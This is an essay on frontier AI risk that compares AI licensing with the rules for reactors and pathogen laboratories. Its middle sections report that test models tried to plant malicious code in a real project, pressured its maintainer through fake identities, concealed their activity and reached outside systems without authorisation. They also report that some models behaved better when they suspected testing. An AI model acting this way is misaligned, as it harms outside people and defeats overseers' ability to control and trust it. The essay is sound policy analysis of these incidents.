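HAWK is a good example for people who expect AI to help defenders. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, written for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) argues that the evaluation process worked as intended, because HAWK's team withdrew the scheme before anyone relied on it. Schemes also failed late before AI could do this work. SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's competitions, turned out to be so weak that a laptop could break it in an hour.

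But the outcome depended on the finders wanting to report the weakness, and on nobody having yet built HAWK into products. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have received less scrutiny than they deserve and may have undiscovered flaws. If a criminal or a hostile government found such a flaw first, it would have no reason to announce it. Even once defenders learned of the flaw, every affected organisation would have to replace the cipher, and the replacement could not protect messages the attacker had already copied.

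The delays in diffusion that Demirer and colleagues measured protect workers from sudden change, but they also leave some organisations exposed to attack for longer. To protect a hospital, someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, write a repair, test it and install it without interrupting patients' care. An attacker only has to find the flaw and use it. If both sides have a model that finds flaws ten times faster, it speeds up most of the attacker's work but only the first stage of the defender's. Anthropic reports that language models are already finding so many software bugs that the people who verify and fix them are struggling to keep up.

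This problem is worst for organisations with few technical staff. A large software company can automate much of its testing and send out repairs quickly, so the defensive record of earlier bug-finding tools is a reasonable guide to how such companies will fare, but a poor one for a school district. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for experts who report flaws in more than just technology companies' products. But they call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming", and explain that resilience requires many agencies and institutions to work together, while restricting AI companies requires only one decision by the executive. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026)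 still described resilience as the most neglected defence. Defenders may well gain more from AI in the long run, but the reply depends on investments that its own supporters say governments have not made.

The physical steps that remain in making a biological weapon are a stronger reason to doubt the worst outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help so that governments can find the gaps. HAWK is not a test of this argument, because breaking a signature scheme takes only computation. The history of laboratory escapes suggests the argument has a limit, since thousands of laboratories already have people with the equipment and the skill. Physical steps are a much greater obstacle to a lone amateur than to a trained scientist with a grudge.

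### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI testing institute, ran one of its simulated hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. It left the internet connection on, which was its standard practice, and switched off the developers' filters against malicious hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions in 10 of these runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations.

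Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used several invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, which also left public messages that later agents found and used. The runs are therefore not independent trials for estimating risk. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. That rate applies only to an unusual situation, in which the task was very hard and AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions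 also made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. However, some of the behaviour occurred in runs where the model had what it needed to solve the task properly.

One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 had good reason to think the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by resuming the attack in a fully simulated setting, after editing the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. After 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They concluded that the model was probably reasoning towards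 whatever let it finish the task.

The same team then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
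| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rates fell to almost zero in Anthropic's newer models but rose in successive OpenAI models. Neither trend is easy to interpret. Anthropic's newer models raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. That suspicion may partly explain their good behaviour. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent may overstate what it would do to real people. GPT-5.5's score of zero offers limited reassurance, because the model mostly stopped when it met obstacles that a more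 capable one might overcome.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests that one evaluation partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The testers did not know about the connection, much as the student in Singapore did not know that his samples contained SARS.

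Anthropic found three of the cases in about 141,000 transcripts where it thought a model could have reached the internet, and the fourth in a set that its first search had missed. A later search that began with about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found nothing else as serious. Such events are therefore rare across all testing, but a per-transcript rate understates the risk because most transcripts come from tasks that gave the model no reason to attack anyone and no way to do it.

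### Reliability before power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand reliability before giving AI power over anything important. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what a system can do in good conditions and what people can depend on it to do. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades to move from easy roads to harder ones, because they could not safely let the cars learn from serious mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

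These are good examples of how customers behave, but AISI was not a customer. It wanted to find the limits of what the models could do, so it gave them internet access and removed the filters before anyone knew how they would behave. An organisation that tests for dangerous abilities cannot wait for proof that a model is reliable, because its tests are meant to provide some of that proof. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In Anthropic's four cases, nobody had decided to grant internet access.

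Both organisations responded as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the security alert. It now requires a justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen. iTnews reports that AISI also searched around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. Accidents can lead to better safeguards in AI, as they did in other industries, provided that the first one is small. This one had gone on for up to three days before the alert, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

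Sandboxes, which isolate a program from other computers, are the closest equivalent of a laboratory's sealed rooms. They are effective and cheap compared with a reactor's containment building. But in July, Mythos 5 could reach the internet without breaking out of its sandbox, because AISI had deliberately opened a route.

### From one developer to a catastrophe

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, and a handful of others are some months behind. Before its release, a new model could do damage in more places than these three companies, including government institutes that test it and partners whom developers invite to use it early. The July attack began at a government institute, so a regulator who watched only the developers' offices would have missed it.

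Neither the July attack nor Anthropic's four cases came close to a catastrophe. The July attack would have become one only if the maintainer had accepted the code, a great many important computers had installed it, it had done serious damage before anyone noticed and removed it, and the victims had been unable to restore their systems. Giving each of these steps a small probability and multiplying them together would be a mistake, because a capable agent can work on one safeguard after another. A tsunami may disable twelve generators at once, but it does not deceive inspectors. When somebody challenged Mythos 5's code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

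A human attacker would face similar obstacles. The attacker would need a capable model without effective safeguards, a flaw in something that millions of people depend on, and enough time to exploit the flaw before someone fixes it. To kill large numbers of people, the attacker would also have to disable services such as hospitals or electricity for long enough to cause deaths, or help someone through the physical steps of making a weapon. HAWK is evidence only that a model can find the flaw, which is one of the early steps.

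Misuse by a capable actor therefore does not belong with electricity. We can be highly confident of this, because misuse takes only one user and the relevant ability existed before the model was on general sale. Misuse resembles a concentrated hazard while a few organisations control access, but the number of possible attackers grows quickly once comparable models are free to download. We should have low confidence that such misuse could already cause a catastrophe. That confidence would rise if a group with modest resources used AI to break a widely used cipher or to shut down hospitals in several countries at once. It would fall if models as capable as Mythos Preview were free for anyone to download for several years without the worst attacks becoming more damaging.

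Harm by a model under test most resembles an escape from a pathogen laboratory. It can happen at a few sites before any product exists, and the people in charge may not know that they have left a route open. Confidence in this classification should be moderate because it relies on a few incidents in one kind of test, all involving hacking tasks. The evidence that such an escape could spread far is much weaker. In July, one person stopped it by looking carefully at the code, whereas no single patient could have stopped the 1977 influenza by being careful. An agent that kept running and copying itself on outside computers after its operators tried to shut it down would be strong evidence that an escape could spread further. The best evidence that the danger is shrinking would be low attack rates among models from several developers, on tasks other than hacking, in tests the models showed no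 sign of recognising.

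## How reactors and pathogen laboratories are licensed

Many governments require reactors and pathogen laboratories to get permission in advance, because a government that waited for accidents might learn of a danger only from a catastrophe. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a power reactor. A laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before keeping anthrax, Ebola virus or any of several dozen other pathogens and toxins. Reactor companies must supply much more evidence of safety before they start than laboratories do.

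### Permission to build and run a reactor

Under the oldest procedure, a company applies for a construction permit and later, when the plant is nearly finished, for an operating licence. In 1989 the NRC added a second route, Part 52, which lets it approve a design once for many sites and issue a combined licence to build and operate. The company must then pass a list of inspections and tests before it loads fuel. In March 2026 the NRC completed a third route, Part 53. Many new designs are not cooled by ordinary water, and their developers previously had to ask for exemptions from rules written for water-cooled reactors.

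The central document in any application is the safety analysis report. In it, the applicant describes the site, including its flood and earthquake risks and what is nearby, and calculates what would happen in a set of accidents that the plant must withstand. One is the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. In a conventional reactor, emergency cooling must then keep the metal tubes around the fuel below about 1,200°C. The applicant must also assume that a large amount of radioactive material has escaped from the core into the containment building. Even then, a person at the site boundary must receive no more than 0.25 sieverts in the worst two hours, which is about the dose from 25 CT scans.

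An applicant proposing a new kind of safety feature must use some combination of analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience to show that it works. In October 2026 the NRC made it easier to use results from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had already authorised. The applicant still has to account for any change in the design or the site.

NRC engineers check the analysis and question the company. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that Congress established, gives separate advice. Neighbours and campaigners can challenge the application at a hearing. The people who will work the controls need their own licences and take NRC examinations to get them.

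The NRC also has numerical goals, which guide its judgment but are not legal limits. One is the goal for core damage, a calculated rate below one in 10,000 reactor-years. Raju gives the goal for a large release, in which the containment fails as well, as one in a million. A reactor that only just met both goals would need a containment that held in 99 of every 100 core-damage accidents:

(1 / 1,000,000) / (1 / 10,000) = 1/100.

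The manufacturers expect their containments to perform less well than that. By their own figures, about 11 percent of core-damage accidents in Areva's EPR and 12 percent in Westinghouse's AP1000 would lead to a large release. Both designs meet the second goal only because the companies calculate such a low rate of core damage. These percentages may be too low, since all three reactors that melted down at Fukushima leaked radioactive material despite their containments.

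Calculated accident rates will matter more under Part 53, which makes probabilistic risk assessment central to the licensing of new designs, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The change gives designers more freedom, but it also makes licensing depend more on a method that has underestimated accidents.

### Inspectors on site and pooled insurance

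Once a reactor is running, NRC inspectors work at the plant full time, normally at least two to a site. The company must tell the NRC about an emergency within an hour and about less urgent problems within four or eight hours. It must also send a written report within 60 days for many events.

The NRC can fine a company or order a reactor to shut down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. Shutdown orders are rare. The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, but these include actions against individuals and against companies that do not run reactors.

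Companies also have to insure against harm to the public. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents and companies would not build reactors without cover. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American power reactors share the bill, up to about $158 million for each reactor. With 94 reactors, the total is

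$500 million + 94 × $158 million = about $15.4 billion.

The companies owe almost nothing above that amount, and Congress has promised only to consider further compensation. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that Fukushima cost about $165 billion, nearly eleven times the fund, though their estimate includes losses the fund would not cover, such as lost electricity production. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears the largest losses.

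In exchange, victims of a serious accident do not have to prove negligence or seek payment from a single bankrupt company. After Three Mile Island, insurers began paying evacuated families within days and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. Because reactor owners share the bill, each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. In 1979 American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another, and the industry set up a similar worldwide system ten years later.

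### Forty-seven years without another American meltdown

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. That record rules out only meltdown rates above about one in 1,500 reactor-years (3 divided by the years observed), so it cannot confirm that the plants meet the goal of one in 10,000. Smaller events are more informative because they are more frequent. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and since the late 1990s it has had fewer than one a year. NRC regulation may not account for all of this decline, because a company loses money whenever its reactor stops and so has its own reason to prevent shutdowns.

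The regulator has also come close to a serious failure. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year because parts on top of the reactor vessel might be cracking, but they agreed to let it run until mid-February. Weeks after it stopped, workers found that leaking acid had corroded a football-sized hole through the vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner money. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

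Japan's regulators were much closer to the industry before Fukushima. Their agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, and gave the agency this figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. A Japanese parliamentary investigation found that regulators and the company had colluded, and that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power to the plant. Japan had licences, inspections and safety analyses, but they offered little protection when the regulator was unwilling to demand expensive changes. In 2012 the government replaced the agency with a more independent one.

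Licensing a reactor in the United States is slow and expensive. NuScale spent about $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for a small reactor design, and the NRC took almost six years to certify it. American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, points out that only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years under the process that Part 53 is meant to improve.

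Those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, are weaker evidence against licensing than the number suggests. The NRC took about four years to approve their combined licences, while construction took more than a decade and the project cost over $30 billion. The NRC also licensed twelve other reactors, which companies abandoned or never started, mainly because gas was cheap and construction was expensive.

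Regulation can also raise construction costs. In 2009 the NRC began requiring new designs to withstand the impact of an airliner, and Westinghouse had to redesign the outer building of the reactor it was about to build at Vogtle. Nobody has separated the costs of such changes from those of poor management and inexperienced builders well enough to estimate what lighter regulation would save.

### The order to speed up the NRC

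Congress had asked for faster licensing before President Trump did. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) traces Part 53 to a 2019 law. A 2024 law required the NRC to make its reviews more efficient. Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, went much further. Power Magazine reports that it gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite all its regulations. It also limited decisions on new reactors to 18 months and decisions on keeping old ones running to 12 months.

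The NRC has missed the November 2026 deadline for rewriting its rules. By May it had completed five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more (NRC, 2026). In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

Many of the finished changes concern procedure. Under a rule completed in October, most contested hearings should end in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings used to start only after NRC staff finished their technical review, but now the two will overlap. This saves time without lowering the standard for reactors, though objectors may have to argue before they see the staff's conclusions.

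Other changes could affect safety more directly. In November the NRC narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to new technologies and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee will have more time for unfamiliar designs but will be less likely to notice a problem in a design that everyone considers routine.

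The NRC is also reconsidering its reliance on the assumption that no dose of radiation is safe, which underlies most projections of Chernobyl's death toll. The 2023 study of nuclear workers gives little support for abandoning the assumption.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because it must now submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh replied that the NRC still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s by splitting up an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC is still separate from the departments that promote nuclear power, unlike Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011, but its mission statement now includes enabling the technology.

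The accident record will not settle this argument soon. At a rate of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, 94 reactors would have one about every 106 years. If weaker regulation doubled the rate, they would have one about every 53 years, and the increase could go unnoticed for several presidencies.

### Registering a dangerous pathogen

In 1995 a man in Ohio with ties to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded with a law regulating shipments of dangerous pathogens. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001 and killed five people, Congress extended the rules to anyone who keeps such material, including private companies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service now administer the rules through the Federal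 Select Agent Program.

The programme covers a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. A site that wants to keep one must register, name a responsible official, and write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. It needs approval before it transfers an agent to another site. Registration lasts at most three years.

Everyone with access needs a security risk assessment, for which the FBI checks criminal and other records. The assessment excludes people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives and users of illegal drugs, among others. These checks are a limited defence against insiders. The FBI concluded that an army scientist with authorised access to anthrax sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. Staff who work with the most dangerous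 agents, known as Tier 1, now also need continuing assessments of their suitability.

In 2024, the latest year with a full report, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities, 36 percent of them academic and 17 percent commercial. Inspectors made 196 visits. Active security assessments covered 8,902 people, and the programme refused access to 18. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

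| | Power reactor | Select-agent laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Licence to build and operate | Registration for up to three years |
| Evidence beforehand | Safety analysis of specified accidents | Security, biosafety and emergency plans |
| Numerical goal for risk | Core damage and large release | None |
| Checks on people | Background checks; examinations for operators | FBI check; more for Tier 1 agents |
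| Inspection | Inspectors based at the plant | Periodic visits |
| Insurance for public harm | Required and pooled | Not required |

Registered laboratories must report any theft, loss or release. In 2024 the programme received no reports of theft and nine of losses. In one case the site recovered the missing material, and the other eight were record-keeping errors. The programme also received 273 reports of releases, which include possible exposures of workers inside the laboratory. None led to illness or to spread outside the laboratory.

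There were 193 release reports in 2018, according to programme records that the campaign group Judicial Watch published. But 127 of those came from unregistered sites, so the total is a poor measure of safety in registered laboratories. An increase in reports could mean more accidents or more honest reporting.

A year without an infection is also weak evidence of safety. Klotz's lower rate implies an average of 0.57 undetected or unreported infections a year among 230 entities, which gives a 57 percent chance of a year with none.

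### What registration misses

Safety failures at federal laboratories embarrassed the programme in 2014. CDC staff failed to kill anthrax bacteria properly before passing them to colleagues who had less protection. Another CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu strain with the deadly H5N1 and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, which discovered the contamination. Garbuglia and colleagues also describe boxes of vials dated between 1946 and 1964, some containing smallpox, in an unsecured government storeroom near Washington.

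Nobody is known to have fallen ill, but the first two incidents happened at the agency that helps to inspect other laboratories. In all three, as in the SARS infection in Singapore, the people involved did not know what they had. Registration and background checks do little to prevent this, because a laboratory can only declare the pathogens it knows about. Such lapses also occur with laboratory equipment. Between 2022 and 2025, federal agencies sold equipment they did not need, some of it subject to export controls, to apparent resellers, according to a government audit quoted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*.

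Regulators also have to keep the list up to date. They added the SARS virus in 2012, nine years after the epidemic and the first laboratory escapes. H2N2 influenza was not on the list when thousands of laboratories received it by mistake in 2004 and 2005, although it was more likely than anthrax to start a pandemic. The programme began as a defence against terrorism, so its list focused on pathogens that would make good weapons, which are not necessarily those that could cause the worst accidents.

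Even for registered laboratories, the rules focus more on workers and security than on the public. Cohen and colleagues note that the routine testing they modelled is not standard practice and that risk assessments sometimes give too little weight to the danger to society.

### From a list of pathogens to a list of outcomes

The Biden administration had written a new policy on risky experiments that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace that policy within 120 days and to stop federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late.

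The new rules, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), define forbidden research by its results instead of by a list of pathogens. They ban federal money for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist vaccines and drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban would plainly cover experiments like Fouchier's with ferrets, whatever virus the researchers used.

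This fixes the main fault of a list, but it requires someone to predict what an experiment will produce. Researchers first assess their own proposals. If an experiment might exceed the threshold, a committee at their institution assesses it, and a new independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals for which researchers declared no such risk. Researchers who unexpectedly create something forbidden must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years.

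As of early December 2026, the review system is not fully in place. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed guidance. The funding suspension that began in May 2025 continues until the guidance and the review body are ready.

The policy also leaves a large gap because it controls only federal funding. A company that pays for its own experiments can still do them, unless they involve a listed agent or break some other law. Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy for such research and told them to propose legislation for any powers they lacked. Fourteen months later, according to the policy, a ban covering everyone still needed a new law. A power reactor, by contrast, needs an NRC licence whoever pays for it.

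### Laboratories without a regulator

Most countries control pathogen laboratories less than the United States does. Garbuglia and colleagues reviewed certification systems in September 2026 and found no binding international oversight and no complete register of high-containment laboratories. Of the 34 African countries that reported at least one laboratory at biosafety level 3, 32 lacked biosafety regulations, legislation or compulsory training. Nearly 92 percent of countries with such a laboratory had no guidelines for research that others could misuse.

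The international standard ISO 35001 covers risk assessment, training, incident reporting and continual improvement, and an outside auditor can certify that a laboratory follows it. But few laboratories use it, many countries do not require certification for a licence, and the standard includes too little about laboratory buildings. Certification can show that a laboratory has good procedures on the day of the audit. It would probably have done more about the poor records and training in Singapore than about the drain at Pirbright, which people already knew was damaged.

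Garbuglia and colleagues propose an independent international body to audit these laboratories. The obstacle is political, because governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to sites that may hold military or commercial secrets. The treaty that bans biological weapons has been in force since 1975 but still has no inspectors. Talks to add them collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose secrets without catching violators.

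## Licensing frontier AI developers

An American company can train, use and sell a frontier AI model without a government licence. Since 2023 researchers and legislators have proposed requiring one, often under rules like those for reactors and pathogen laboratories.

### What the proposals borrow

Much of this work starts from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, users find ways around a released model's safeguards, and the same abilities soon spread to other people. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a regulator to set and enforce safety standards and make developers register and report. Licensing was one of their options for enforcement. OpenAI also called for licences that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws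 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues drew on nuclear regulation to argue that developers should have to show that their activities keep risk below a limit the regulator sets. Engineers call the developer's argument for this a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, lists four ways to make this case for AI. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

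AISI's simulated attacks suggest that some of these arguments are fragile. If a model fails to attack mainly because of practical obstacles, as GPT-5.5 did, its successor may overcome them. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when models suspect they are being tested, as Anthropic's newer ones often did. Arguments about controls are probably easier to check, because a regulator can hire people to try to defeat the controls. None of these arguments yet has a basis comparable to the physics behind a reactor's safety analysis.

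Other proposals copy how regulators supervise a site once it is running. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as federal inspectors work at reactors. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends programmes against insider threats, which would partly serve the same purpose as FBI checks in pathogen laboratories.

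*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes American reactor insurance as a model. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable, up to a cap, for certain disasters even if nobody could prove negligence. Without insurance, a company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay at most 5 percent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and press for stricter rules. But they would have to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and in the 1950s private insurers refused to cover the worst reactor accidents. The public would also bear any losses above the cap, as it does for reactors.

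### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026, including by making a developer withdraw a model. But a developer does not need approval before release. Hatz points out that the Act draws on product-safety law rather than nuclear regulation.

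California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and amendments have made it similar to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Both cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most duties apply to those with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

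Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. It must also publish a report when it releases a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but only 72 hours in New York.

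New York comes closest to registration. A large developer must file a statement with the state's financial regulator before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the regulator can see who is working on frontier models. It includes no evidence that the models are safe, whereas even a pathogen laboratory must submit safety plans when it registers.

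On July 6, 2026, Illinois's governor signed the first state law to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

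The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a classified test of models' hacking ability. Developers whose models score above a threshold may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order says that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing. CAISI, the federal testing centre, also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

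In September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. In December they agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

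| Rule | Status | Main requirement | Government approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | No, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure and incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Disclosure, incident reports, a filed statement | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from 2028 | Disclosure, incident reports, yearly audit | No |
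| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary early access for government | No |
| September accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors | No |

None of these laws requires developers to get a licence. The EU requires them to reduce risks, while the American state laws mostly require them to disclose what they do about risks.

Congress is considering stronger measures but has passed none. Three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would set federal safety standards and have officials test models before companies use them internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Under its July version, the government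 would have licensed the organisations that verify developers' safety work, while the largest developers would only have had to register (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act section by section*). Senate negotiators have drafted a separate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

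### A site, a training run, a model or a company

A reactor licence covers a particular plant at a fixed location. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a data centre, which is easy to find. A site licence could require good locks, secure networks and background checks. But the trained model is a file that its owner can move to another building in an afternoon. A licence for the developer's own sites would not have covered the attack of July 2026, which began during a test that AISI, a British government institute, was running.

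Licensing each training run would let a regulator act before the hazard existed. But a developer, unlike a reactor designer, cannot say in advance what the trained model will be able to do. A license application could describe only the precautions, such as who would have access and when the company would pause training to test the model.

Licensing models is attractive mainly because a regulator can test a finished model, but it is difficult because models change so often. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take years to certify a reactor design, while AI companies replace their best models within months. Regulators would also have to decide when an update counts as a new model.

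A company licence avoids some of these problems. It could cover security, staff, testing and internal use continuously, with extra checks for a large training run or a release, so it fits the risk of accidents best. Its weakness is that a company's size is an imperfect sign of danger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, criticises an earlier bill because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained frontier models without having any obligations under it. The July version used training operations together with revenue and spending on AI, and its top tier would have covered roughly five companies.

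### Counting operations

Most of these rules use computing power to decide which models they cover. A regulator can estimate it before training starts, when the model cannot yet be tested. Europe's chemical rules similarly apply to any site with more than a set weight of a dangerous substance. But the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year, while the toxicity of a tonne of methyl isocyanate does not change.

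Before California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was vetoed in 2024, critics argued that a fixed threshold could eventually catch routine AI development while missing smaller models that gained dangerous abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

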